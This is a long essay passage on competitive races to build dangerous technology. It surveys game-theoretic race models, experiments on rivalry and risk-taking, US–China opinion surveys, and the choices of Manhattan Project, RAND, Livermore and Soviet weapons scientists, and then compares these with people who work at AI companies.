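|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 39% | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 10% | 42% | 67% |

In every case compared, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak will cut precautions because it can't win otherwise, and a team that knows a rival is close behind will cut them to stay ahead.

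In the middle row, two teams that hardly mind which of them wins still run a 39% chance of disaster. Each team knows only its own capability, so a team that becomes more careful risks losing to one that is both weaker and more reckless. AI companies use similar reasoning when they say that a careful developer has to stay at the front.

When every team's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The trailing team can either let the leader win or overtake it by setting its own safety level lower than the leader's by the size of the lead. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that doesn't make overtaking attractive. With a lead of 0.25, that level is 0.5 if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.25 if enmity is 1.

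The formula supports Anthropic's claim that a wider American lead would leave more room for caution. But if enmity doubles, the leader needs twice the lead to stay equally safe. A government that widens its lead while persuading both countries that defeat would mean losing everything may therefore be no safer.

Teams in the model that lack information about capabilities hold no false beliefs. They know the range of possible capabilities and assume that they are as likely to be ahead as behind. The US Air Force in 1960, by contrast, firmly believed in Soviet missiles that did not exist. This difference helps explain why information is dangerous in the model, even though satellite photographs calmed the argument over the missile gap, which ignorance had made worse.

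Other theorists have since studied races between states. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) cites models by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) and by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), among others, that analyse how uncertainty, information and competition can lead states to deploy technology rashly or spend too little on safety.

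### Racing at a loss

In Armstrong's model, all teams are equally hostile to each other. Polborn (2025), an economist at Vanderbilt, instead lets players value winning differently. His paper opens with the atomic scientists of 1942 in America and Germany. In his model, all players still race equally hard, and whether a given pace can last depends only on the most reckless player. If that is right, one side's belief in a civilisational struggle could set the pace for a rival that does not share it.

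Polborn also finds that a race becomes dangerous once there are two competitors, but that further competitors reduce recklessness. Armstrong and colleagues find that further competitors increase it when teams have no information. In a newer model, Polborn and two colleagues also find that more competitors are worse. The effect of adding competitors therefore depends on the model's assumptions.

In that newer model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. Adding firms shifts the industry's resources towards speed. Firms expect to gain from reaching AGI until their number passes a critical level, after which they expect AGI to do them more harm than good but race anyway.

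Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), her school's news service. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The model formalises the replacement argument and does not depend on ideology. The argument would hold even if every firm were American and wished its competitors well in every other respect.

The same model also partly supports critics of the replacement argument, which is that one firm's restraint won't change what others do. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down in response. But such a commitment is hard to make convincing, because a company can announce a slowdown and carry on in private.

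The number of firms also changes the effect of resources. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they can spend more on both speed and safety, but beyond the critical number of firms it makes AGI more dangerous. Limits on computing power could therefore improve or reduce safety, depending on how many firms are racing.

Tan's *The Suicide Region* tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up their AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in a global catastrophe. Under the standard theory of investment, people should wait when the outcome is extremely uncertain. Tan explains the behaviour as a contest in which each side moves early to stop the other from getting there first. If Beijing is not racing to AGI at all, part of this behaviour may have a simpler explanation.

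All these models either take the players' feelings about each other as given or leave them out. They can show what follows if enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, but not whether a speech, a strategy paper or a magazine article can raise it. Psychologists have tested parts of that question.

### Rivals on the football field

*Going for It on Fourth Down* (To, Kilduff and colleagues, 2018) studied American professional football, where coaches' risky choices are public and recorded. After a touchdown, a team can kick for one extra point, which worked 98.6% of the time, or try for two by carrying or throwing the ball into the end zone, which worked 45.7% of the time. The average returns are nearly equal, but the two-point attempt is riskier. A team that has failed to gain ten yards in three attempts can likewise kick the ball away or "go for it" on the fourth.

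The data covered every regular-season game from 2002 to 2010, including 11,076 decisions after touchdowns and 35,870 on fourth down. To and colleagues measured rivalry in three ways: a list of ten historic rivalries from the league's website, a count of web pages about each pairing, and the votes of 56 fans who had passed a quiz. They adjusted for the score, the time left, the position of the ball, the strength of the teams and many other factors.

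| Decision | Risky choice, all games (raw) | Against non-rivals (adjusted) | Against rivals (adjusted) | Raw correlation with rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going for two points | 4.95% | 4.86% | 6.67% | 0.017 |
| Going for it on fourth down | 12.14% | 12.10% | 12.96% | 0.006 |

The adjusted figures cover the rivalries on the league's list. To and colleagues describe the increases as 37% for two-point attempts and 7% for fourth-down attempts, which are gaps of only 1.8 and 0.9 percentage points. About one decision in twenty came in a game between listed rivals, so the gaps amount to roughly ten extra two-point attempts and fifteen extra fourth-down attempts over nine seasons.

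The raw correlations are close to zero, and neither is statistically significant. To and colleagues report that the relationship becomes significant only when they adjust for differences between teams and seasons. This adjustment is reasonable, since some coaches gamble far more than others, but an effect that depends on it deserves less confidence than one that appears in the raw figures.

In a further analysis of the same games, rivalry had no detectable effect on the fourth-down decisions of teams at least 14 points ahead, which won 92% of the time. The same pattern did not appear in two-point decisions, so the evidence for it is thin, but it fits the formula in which a wide lead allows the leader more safety.

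### A hat and a writing exercise

Football records cannot prove that rivalry caused the gambles, so To and colleagues also ran an experiment at the University of Arizona. They chose students who felt strong loyalty to the university and strong rivalry towards Arizona State, its opponent since 1899. Each student played against a stranger who secretly worked for the researchers and wore a hat from either Arizona State or Colorado, a university that Arizona fans care much less about.

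Before playing, the students spent five minutes writing about the relationship between the two universities. One group had a century of antagonism to write about, while the other had little. This makes the experiment the closest the literature has to a test of a rivalry narrative. But it did not vary the hat, the writing and the existing dislike separately, so it is unclear how much the writing contributed.

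The game had 32 face-down cards, of which 30 were worth ten points each and two wiped out the round's score. Players chose how many to turn over. Across the four rounds that counted, the 137 students in the final analysis turned over an average of 81 cards against a rival and 69 against a Colorado fan. The difference is 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind.

Students turned over about 20 cards a round when competing against a rival and 17 otherwise. By the odds the researchers gave them, the best average score came from stopping at ten or eleven cards, which would earn about 47 points a round. Stopping at 17 would earn about 36, and stopping at 20 about 27. The students were already taking too much risk, and rivalry made them take more. They could not learn this from experience, because To and colleagues had rigged the rounds that counted so that the bad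 cards turned up only near the end.

Heart rates rose by about eight beats a minute against the rival and by three against the other opponent. The students facing a rival also scored higher on a questionnaire about what they hoped to achieve, but their concern with avoiding losses did not change. In terms of the break-even rule, rivalry seems to have made the one-dollar prize for winning look bigger without changing how the danger looked.

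### Ordinary competition and skilled workers

Hangen, Elliot and Jamieson (2016), in *The Opposing Processes Model of Competition*, tested competition without a prior rivalry in a smaller experiment. They randomly assigned 115 people to play a version of the same card game with or without competition. Competitors were more physically aroused, but on average they took no more risk.

Competitors differed in ways the average did not show. Those whose heart and blood-vessel responses were typical of people rising to a challenge took more risks than those whose responses were typical of people under threat. These responses were not randomly assigned, so they may reflect differences between people that would have affected their play anyway.

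The two experiments are compatible, because one compared competition with no competition and the other compared a hated opponent with an ordinary one. An experiment with 115 people would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in Arizona, but it could easily have missed one half that size. Together, the experiments suggest that the relationship with the opponent matters more than the contest itself, but with about 250 people in total, they are limited evidence for that conclusion.

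*When Rivalry Backfires* (Grad, Riedl and Kilduff, 2026), a much larger study, used records of online programming contests among 16,846 software developers to test whether people perform better against rivals. The platform grouped contestants at random, so chance decided who met a rival, meaning a similar developer they had often faced and narrowly beaten or lost to. On average, developers performed better against rivals.

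But rivalry hurt less skilled developers and those in danger of dropping to a lower status. A contest can therefore help a confident team and harm a struggling one, and nations do not choose which of their laboratories will feel threatened.

Of these groups, the developers are the closest to the people who build AI, but the contests measured their performance and did not measure their caution. Better work under pressure would increase Δq, so builders may be partly right about the benefits of a rival. Kilduff also co-wrote the football paper, so these studies do not come from independent laboratories.

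### A simulated AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han built a game that looks much more like an AI race. They recruited people online, paired them and told each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won 100 units of the game's money, and players who tied shared it.

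Unsafe moves raised the risk of a setback that would make the winner lose everything earned in the game. The risk was proportional to the share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions held. Players chose unsafe development equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, though the researchers had expected more caution at 90%. They had also expected people who disliked risk in a separate test to play more safely, but the test results did not predict how people played. The researchers added the 10% group after registering the study.

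The rules may explain part of the first failure. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who stays safe against an always-safe opponent ends up with 59 units. A player who instead makes a single unsafe move has a 10% chance of losing everything but an expected payoff of about 99 units, because that move raises their share of the prize from half to all of it. Being slightly less careful than the other player brought a large expected gain at every level of risk, as it does for Armstrong's hostile teams.

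The findings that gave the paper its title came from a later exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The strongest pattern was imitation. In the fullest version of the analysis, a player who was level with the opponent and had just played safe had almost twice the odds of switching to an unsafe move if the opponent had just made one.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, the one who was further ahead was less likely to make an unsafe move. This result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han say that these are associations and do not show that one move caused the next. In the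 earlier contest experiments they review, people often gambled more when they were unlikely to win, which does support the general idea.

The experiment also has limits as a test of rivalry. Every player had an opponent under the same rules, so it cannot show how people would have played alone. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe from AI or a weapon would mostly hurt other people. The researchers varied the size of the danger but told every player the same thing about the rival. Losing to the other company meant losing some money, and the researchers did not present it as a threat to a way of life.

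### Stories about China

Survey researchers have come closer to testing the rivalry narrative itself. For *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly assigned 2,000 Americans to four groups. One group read a short article, with a quotation from a national security official, in favour of heavy US investment in AI to stay ahead of China. Another read a warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. A third read a similar warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking, with an appeal to use AI for all humanity. The fourth read no article.

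Everyone then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

The nationalist article made no detectable difference. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but Hawking's changed little. Many people agreed with both statements, and GovAI reports in an appendix that the correlation between the two answers was almost zero (−0.05). Respondents did not see racing and cooperating as alternatives unless somebody pointed it out.

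The experiment is weak evidence that talk of beating China does not sway the public, because all four groups, including the one that read no article, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The nationalist article therefore added only a little to the race framing that every participant had already seen. The experiment also dates from before ChatGPT, when few people had used a capable chatbot, and participants gave their opinions about policy, not about how large a risk of disaster they would accept.

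Newer surveys have mostly varied factors other than rivalry. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries, including China and the United States, in which people compared regulatory policies with randomly varied rules and enforcers. On average they preferred safety to innovation, although the result for China alone was not statistically significant. The experiment did not include a rival.

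Two other surveys contain no experiment but offer clues about where enmity comes from. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership in it but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that the worry comes from general views of China rather than fears about AI. If so, people have largely formed their estimate of D before they consider AI, and a speech about AI needs only to remind them of it.

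*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found that those with hawkish views on foreign policy were more willing to support military uses of AI. People who saw AI as risky were also more willing, contrary to the paper's prediction. The paper suggests that some people treat the danger as a reason for their own side to have the technology, which is the logic of the break-even rule with Δq × D added. A simpler explanation is that people who think AI is powerful rate it as both more dangerous and more useful to an army. Neither survey can establish which way the influence runs. In April 2026, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that a majority of Americans prefer stricter rules when made to choose.

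### No experiment on builders

None of these experiments tested people who build dangerous technology, and apparently no other published experiment has. The football coaches come closest to real decision-makers, because they were experienced, well paid and answerable for the result. But a coach learns within seconds whether a gamble has failed, makes the same choice again a week later, and risks only the score, whereas Compton could not have learned by trial and error whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

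No one has isolated the narrative's effect on risk tolerance. A direct test would give AI engineers the same facts about a model, its chance of causing a disaster and a competitor's progress. Half would read that the competitor was a business like their own, and half that it served a government intent on ending their way of life. Each engineer would then give the highest chance of disaster at which the project should continue. Because the groups would differ only in the narrative they read, a difference in their answers would show its effect.

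Even that would measure only what engineers say in private about an imaginary model. At work they answer to managers and investors, work with colleagues who have already decided to stay, and have spent years on the project before anyone asks them about its risks.

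## Mission, duty and the decision to stay

Many of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb had joined the project because they feared a German one. American investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany had no crash programme, and Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, ten weeks before the Trinity test. If fear of a German bomb was what kept the physicists at work, some of them should have left once it had gone, but only one is known to have done so.

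The break-even rule is little help with a choice like theirs. One physicist's resignation from a project with thousands of employees does not noticeably change the chance of a catastrophe or the rival's prospects, so both effects being compared are close to zero. The decision then depends on what staying or leaving would mean to that person, and a sense of mission can make leaving feel like desertion.

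### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, thought of a bomb in early 1939, when he found that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and he tried to put it out of his mind. He described what happened next to the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989, in the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*. In August 1939 he asked his old professor in Poland whether he should work on a bomb. The professor left the decision to Rotblat's conscience but said he would not do it himself. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland, and Rotblat took a plan to James Chadwick, who ran the Liverpool physics laboratory where Rotblat worked. He had persuaded himself that a bomb was needed to deter Hitler from using one, a reason narrow enough that he could tell when it stopped applying.

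Rotblat reached Los Alamos in January 1944. That March, over dinner at the Chadwicks' house, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, remarked that the project's purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, Rotblat recalled this as the "real purpose". Four years later he remembered Groves calling it one of the purposes. The remark shocked him because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. In October Chadwick told him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

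Army intelligence nearly stopped him from leaving. Its agents had compiled a thick dossier claiming that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He could disprove the dates it gave, and the intelligence chief admitted that the dossier was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. As a result, the one man who acted on the argument about Germany could not present it to his colleagues.

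Rotblat later tried to explain why other scientists had stayed on the Manhattan Project. The reason he heard most often was curiosity. People wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and put off the argument about using the bomb until after the test. Others put it off until Japan was beaten, because they believed the bomb would save many American lives. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all of these people were a minority with a social conscience, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

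He gave no numbers, and he was reconstructing other people's motives from conversations he had either before he announced his departure or long after the war. But some of those people have described their own motives in similar terms. Byers (2002) reports in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* that Richard Feynman, asked late in life how he felt about his part in building the bomb, replied that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he had joined.

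### What the others knew

Pablo, a commenter in an online discussion of the episode, argues that everyone at Los Alamos had the information Rotblat acted on, and that people who have invested heavily in a project become unlikely to abandon it even when they learn there is no race. The second point is persuasive, but the first is overstated. Rotblat told Sherwin that Chadwick heard things from intelligence that others did not. Sherwin was surprised that anyone had known by October, because the direct evidence came from the American investigators in Europe, and he said Los Alamos learned of their findings much later.

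The German surrender is a better test because nobody could have missed it. Frank Oppenheimer, a physicist on the project, describes that day in *Day After Trinity*, a documentary about his brother Robert. According to the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's unchecked transcript, he said that most of the fervour for the bomb had come from hatred of fascism in Germany, yet after the surrender "nobody slowed up one little bit". He didn't think the war with Japan explained this. He thought they were caught up in the machinery and anxious to make the thing work.

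The war with Japan was still a serious reason to continue. Paul Olum, who had calculated the bomb's energy release, told a student newspaper, the Oregon Daily Emerald (1982), that he had expected hundreds of thousands of deaths in an invasion. But this was not the reason he had come to Los Alamos. According to Byers, the scientists commonly knew that Japan lacked the resources to make an atomic bomb, so they now hoped to prevent a longer war, which would have been terrible but a far smaller loss than a Nazi victory. By the break-even rule, they should therefore have accepted less risk, but there is no sign that anyone at Los Alamos worked that out.

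Aaron Novick, who spoke to the newspaper alongside Olum, had measured the plutonium left in the Trinity crater. He remembered that a colleague assigned to the same job had gone back to Los Alamos in fright because Fermi had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at one in ten. Novick stayed and did the work. Fermi was almost certainly joking, and Novick was recalling the story 37 years later. If Novick had believed the figure, he would have been accepting a one in ten chance of ending the world after Germany, the rival that might have justified the risk, had surrendered. More probably, he trusted that his seniors would not have gone ahead if the risk were that high.

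### Wilson's meeting

Robert Wilson, who led the cyclotron group and later the research division, tried to get people to discuss whether to continue. He had been a pacifist before the war. In the documentary he said a Nazi victory had seemed to threaten "a thousand years of dark ages" and the end of everything he and his colleagues meant by civilisation.

His fullest account is in the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982. He put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", the laboratory's word for the bomb. Oppenheimer warned him that army intelligence would make trouble. Wilson held the meeting anyway, in the cyclotron building, and Oppenheimer came and dominated it. Wilson dated the meeting to between January and April 1945 and said about twenty people attended, but in the documentary he said 30 to 50. He was sure the group had asked why they were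 still making a bomb when the war in Europe was effectively won.

Oppenheimer answered that they should finish the bomb for the sake of the peace. Delegates would meet in San Francisco on 25 April to set up the United Nations, and the scientists suspected that the army would keep the bomb secret after the war if nobody had set one off. The delegates would then plan the peace without knowing about the weapon most likely to destroy it. By the end of the meeting everyone agreed that they should build the bomb and demonstrate it, so they went back to the laboratory and worked harder.

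The argument was thoughtful, but it set a deadline that the project missed. Delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, twenty days before the Trinity test. Wilson mentions no second meeting at which anyone pointed this out. Once the group had found a good reason to continue, it seems to have stopped checking whether that reason still held.

Wilson said in the documentary that he could not understand why he had not walked away when Germany fell. The idea "simply was not in the air", and he knew of nobody who had suggested leaving or had left, partly because army intelligence had imposed silence on Rotblat. Wilson thought he and the others had stayed because they were like automatons, programmed to do one thing. He had been working nearly every night until he was ready to drop.

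Olum thought in hindsight that they should have stopped when Germany surrendered, but he immediately added that the Russians would have built the bomb, and so would the Americans. He ended the interview by saying "We had no choice", because Hitler might have had the bomb. That was a good reason for joining, but it doesn't explain why he stayed during the ten weeks after the surrender.

### The vote at Chicago

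By then the project's Chicago laboratory had solved most of its main problems and had less to do, which Byers connects with the amount of discussion there. The younger scientists held seminars about the future of atomic energy despite army orders to meet only in twos and threes. In June, senior scientists led by the physicist James Franck sent Washington a report urging a demonstration in an uninhabited place. A panel that included Oppenheimer and Compton replied within days that there was "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Both laboratories faced the same rival in the same war, so having more time to think may explain part of the difference between them. But Chicago also had Franck and Szilard, and its scientists had less unfinished work to hold their curiosity.

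In July Compton had Daniels poll the laboratory. Daniels gave the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to members of their groups, and each person put the number of their preferred option in an envelope (Daniels, 1945, *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*). About two-thirds of the academic staff he had set out to poll voted.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing a prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
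| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States before Japanese representatives, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Withhold the bomb from military use, but demonstrate it publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

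The most popular option was also the vaguest, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean a blast over an empty bay or an attack on a naval base. Of the 150 voters, 131 chose an option that allowed full use of the bomb if Japan did not surrender, and 108 of them wanted to give some form of warning first. The first bombs were nearly ready by then, so stopping work would have changed little in the war with Japan, but the poll did not measure how many people would have chosen to stop because Daniels did not offer that option.

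Szilard, who had done as much as anyone to get the project started, was meanwhile collecting signatures for *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, the day after the Trinity test. The signers' original reason for the work had been fear of an atomic attack on the United States, and they wrote that "with the defeat of Germany, this danger is averted". They asked the president to make the decision personally, and not to use the bomb unless Japan had first seen detailed surrender terms and rejected them.

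The petition's signers also held that the American lead brought with it "the obligation of restraint", because a nation that set the precedent of using such weapons might open an era of devastation. Anyone in a race could use the same argument. In the formal race models, a long lead lets the leader be cautious with little risk of losing, but the signers thought it also made caution a duty.

Seventy people signed the petition, from laboratory technicians to the physicist Eugene Wigner. They objected to how the government might use the bomb, but none is known to have resigned over it. According to WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, Groves had the petition classified and kept it from the president. Gene Dannen, who published the text, found two later lists in the same file that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates many of them left the project. He infers that officials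 used the lists to retaliate, which is plausible but unproven.

### Recruits to a mission

Rotblat and Wilson had joined in wartime, when most people their age were doing something for the war, but Daniel Ellsberg joined the RAND Corporation, which did secret research for the Air Force, in peacetime. His account in *The Doomsday Machine* of how the place felt is among the best descriptions of how a sense of mission affects the people who share it.

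Ellsberg arrived in the summer of 1958, when fear of the missile gap was at its height, and worked seventy-hour weeks reading secret studies. Researchers came and went at all hours, and at lunch they talked only about work. At his first meeting, as the most junior person in the room, he gave an opinion, and the strategist Herman Kahn told him he was absolutely wrong. Ellsberg was delighted, because his friends at university had talked to each other like that, and he felt he had found a home. He thought his colleagues were "in the most literal sense working to save the world".

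They also acted on the belief. Ellsberg and another young economist, Alain Enthoven, turned down a generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect. When Ellsberg's former adviser at Harvard accused him of selling out for a high salary, Ellsberg replied that he would work there for nothing. He admits that the salary was as high as any his father had ever earned, but it is hard to explain his refusal of the pension by money.

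Secrecy strengthened the bond. At dinner parties the men would gather in a corner to share secrets while their wives, who had no clearances, sat in another room. Ellsberg writes of an "enlivening burden", the belief that he and his colleagues knew more about the coming danger than generals, Congress or even the president. People who believe this about themselves will find it hard to take an outsider's doubts seriously.

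Ellsberg published this almost sixty years later, after decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons, and he may have sharpened the contrast with his later beliefs. It is also one man's view of one institution. Still, he had no motive to make RAND sound attractive, and he describes it with affection. The disappearance of the missile gap in 1961 undermined much of what he had believed about Soviet aims, but he stayed in the work and took a job at the Pentagon three years later.

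### Livermore's private doubts

Hugh Gusterson, an English anthropologist, studied weapons scientists who had undergone no such conversion. He had been an anti-nuclear activist in San Francisco in the 1980s, and his views softened after he debated a Livermore scientist at a high school, according to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*. In 1987 he moved to the town of Livermore to begin research for his book *Nuclear Rites*.

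In his talk *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, Gusterson explains how he got to know weapons scientists although he had no security clearance and could enter little of the laboratory besides its cafeteria. He knew one person in the town, the son of a weapons scientist. One evening the father spent three hours telling Gusterson his life story, and the next day he gave him the names of five colleagues, who referred him to others. For two years Gusterson shared houses with laboratory staff, and he went to their churches and played on their sports teams.

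He expected to find conservatives who feared Soviet domination, but there were more liberals than conservatives, and some had marched against the Vietnam War. About 70% were active Christians. Asked why they had taken the job, they seldom mentioned politics. They liked the teamwork, the computers and the relaxed atmosphere, and they were glad to escape the grant applications and tenure battles of university life. An administrator who left to join the anti-nuclear movement thought that most employees, like himself, had needed work and found a job at good pay. His account appears in a passage of the book reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, which criticises the weapons laboratories. At Livermore, then, the mission was a much weaker reason for joining than it had been at Los Alamos or RAND.

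Staff seem to have come to believe in the mission after they joined, through a theory about deterrence. They told Gusterson that nuclear weapons kept the peace and that nobody would ever use them. In a 2008 radio interview, later excerpted in Guernica magazine, Gusterson recalled one who said he could never work on conventional weapons because that would be immoral. In terms of the break-even rule, these people thought the risk was close to zero, rather than accepting a high risk for their country's sake.

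The nuclear tests seem to have strengthened that confidence. According to MIT Technology Review's summary of the book, each successful test in Nevada deepened the scientists' shared assumption that competent people could control these weapons, and the assumption carried over to the political and military world in which the weapons would be used. But a test can only show that a weapon works, not what a president will do in a crisis or whether a radar operator will make a mistake.

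Gusterson asked everyone about the ethics of the work, and people repeatedly told him he was lucky to have found them, because their colleagues did not think about such things. He concluded that many of them did, but that the laboratory gave them nowhere to do so together. Each doubter therefore had reason to feel alone and to mistake everyone else's silence for confidence, whereas Wilson's meeting, whatever its faults, had at least brought doubters together.

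Gusterson never observed the staff at work, so his fieldwork cannot show how they behaved there. His sample grew through introductions from one friendly scientist, which favours people who got along with each other and were willing to talk. It mostly excludes people who had refused a job at Livermore or had left in disgust. He also did not compare the staff with physicists elsewhere, so he cannot show that the laboratory changed their minds.

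One belief his subjects held does resemble the civilisational narrative. Most felt strongly that Western countries were "stable, mature, and rational enough" to be trusted with nuclear weapons, and that countries such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea were not. They were not passionate about opposing Communism, but they took for granted that the weapons were safe in the hands of people like themselves.

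### Leaving it to the state

Sakharov had much more reason than the Livermore staff to distrust the government he worked for. He refused an invitation to join the Communist Party because of its past crimes. Yet he wrote, in a passage printed by The New York Review of Books, that when he joined the hydrogen bomb group in 1948 he had "no doubts about the vital importance of creating a Soviet superweapon", for both his country and the world's balance of power.

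In his memoirs, quoted by the American Institute of Physics, Andrei Sakharov recalled that nobody had asked whether he wanted to take part. He wrote that he had no real choice about the work, but that the absorption and energy he brought to it were his own. One reason, though not the main one, was the chance to do "superb physics". He also described a poor and hungry country making enormous sacrifices for the project, which made him and his colleagues determined that these should not be in vain. They were "possessed by a true war psychology". Novick similarly described "a kind of war psychosis" at Los Alamos that people who had not lived through it would struggle to understand.

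The state in turn told Sakharov that his work was good. According to *Patriotic Work*, a London Review of Books review of his memoirs, he became a full member of the Academy of Sciences at 32 and received the state's highest civilian medal three times. At a Kremlin banquet in 1962, Khrushchev hugged him and thanked him for helping to prevent a new war. Sakharov's account is honest, but he could not have given it in 1950. He wrote it after he had become the state's best-known critic, partly, he said, to explain his dedication to himself.

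American officials also treated loyalty to the state as the way to serve humanity. Byers quotes a passage from Compton's memoir in which Compton asks Groves whether he would put the welfare of the United States above that of mankind. Groves said that mankind came first, but challenged Compton to name any agency that could do more for it than the United States. A Soviet official could have given the same answer about the Soviet Union. Scientists who accept this reasoning can see themselves as serving humanity while letting their government decide what humanity needs.

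### Going ahead without the race

On 27 March 1945, before Germany surrendered, Groves recorded a talk with the Under Secretary of War, who had asked whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. Groves replied that he had not heard of any flinching, and that it would make a "complete mess" of things, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. They agreed that Germany's defeat "would remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead.

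The note is better evidence than any of the recollections, because Groves wrote it at the time and had no wish to be quoted. It shows that he understood the race was over and had other reasons ready for continuing, one of them the embarrassment of stopping. The project's military planners had been thinking about Japanese targets since at least May 1943, when they favoured dropping the first bomb on a concentration of the Japanese fleet. They reasoned that if it failed to explode, the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn from it. In 1945, then, the government was continuing a plan that many of its scientists had not known about more than it was switching rivals. Groves already had the Soviet Union in mind as well.

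Livermore's weapons work outlived the contest that first justified it, as the work at Los Alamos had. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States held its last nuclear test in 1992, and staff told Gusterson that their greatest fear was of disappearing as a community. But the government gave the laboratories powerful computers and lasers to simulate explosions, and by the time of his talk it was spending more on nuclear weapons research than its Cold War average. Ageing warheads do need looking after, and Russia kept thousands of its own, so this spending does not prove that the security rationale was a pretext.

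### From RAND to the AI companies

People who work on AI risk have recognised their own circle in Ellsberg's chapter. They mention the urgency, the sense of knowing something the public does not, and the blunt arguments. They also know people who pay nothing into a pension or say they would work for free.

The likeness between AI companies and RAND is an impression formed by members of a community that includes academics and campaigners as well as company staff, and nobody has counted how many staff have pensions. Long hours and shop talk are also normal at start-ups that make nothing dangerous. AI companies and RAND differ from ordinary start-ups in that many of their staff believe the survival of mankind may depend on their work. This belief can support caution, but Ellsberg's colleagues concluded from it that their own side had to be stronger.

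AI staff are much freer to leave than Rotblat was. They can resign without permission from army intelligence and join a competitor, and some have resigned or lost their jobs after disagreements about safety. But they also have the reasons for staying that Gusterson heard at Livermore, such as good colleagues, interesting problems and better computers than any university can offer. They are also paid much more than RAND staff were, which gives them another reason to stay.

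AI researchers are also less likely than the scientists at Los Alamos to see their rivals disappear. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly so that Google would not be alone in controlling powerful AI. Two years later Altman was warning American officials about China. Each leading company now has several American and several Chinese competitors. When Germany surrendered, a scientist at Los Alamos could have asked whether to go on. A researcher whose company has six or seven rivals will probably never have such an occasion, and so would have to decide in advance what would make them stop.

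Staff who stay to make the technology safer have a stronger argument than any that Rotblat listed, because a good safety researcher might reduce the chance of catastrophe, whereas staying out of curiosity or for the sake of a career does not. The best example in their favour is Los Alamos, where insiders worked out that a bomb would not ignite the air. Secrecy meant that no outsider could have done this. If everyone who worried about the question had resigned in 1942, the bomb would probably have gone ahead with less competent checking. An employee can reasonably believe that a less careful person would replace them.

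One objection is that safety work can help a company release its models sooner and reassure people who would otherwise object. Whether staying reduces the risk therefore depends on what the company does with the results. Compton had told Oppenheimer that the bomb should not be made unless the theorists could rule out ignition, so their calculation could in principle have stopped the project. A safety team whose findings can delay a release is in a comparable position, while one that can only write reports is closer to the Chicago petitioners, who made a strong written case but had no power to ensure that anyone read it.

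People can also leave a company in the name of safety, but their leaving may not slow development. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly because they wanted a company that gave safety more weight, and Anthropic is now one of OpenAI's closest competitors. Their example may well have made the industry more careful. But in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each additional firm shifts the industry's effort from safety towards speed, so the founders' example would have to outweigh that shift for their departure to have made the industry safer overall.

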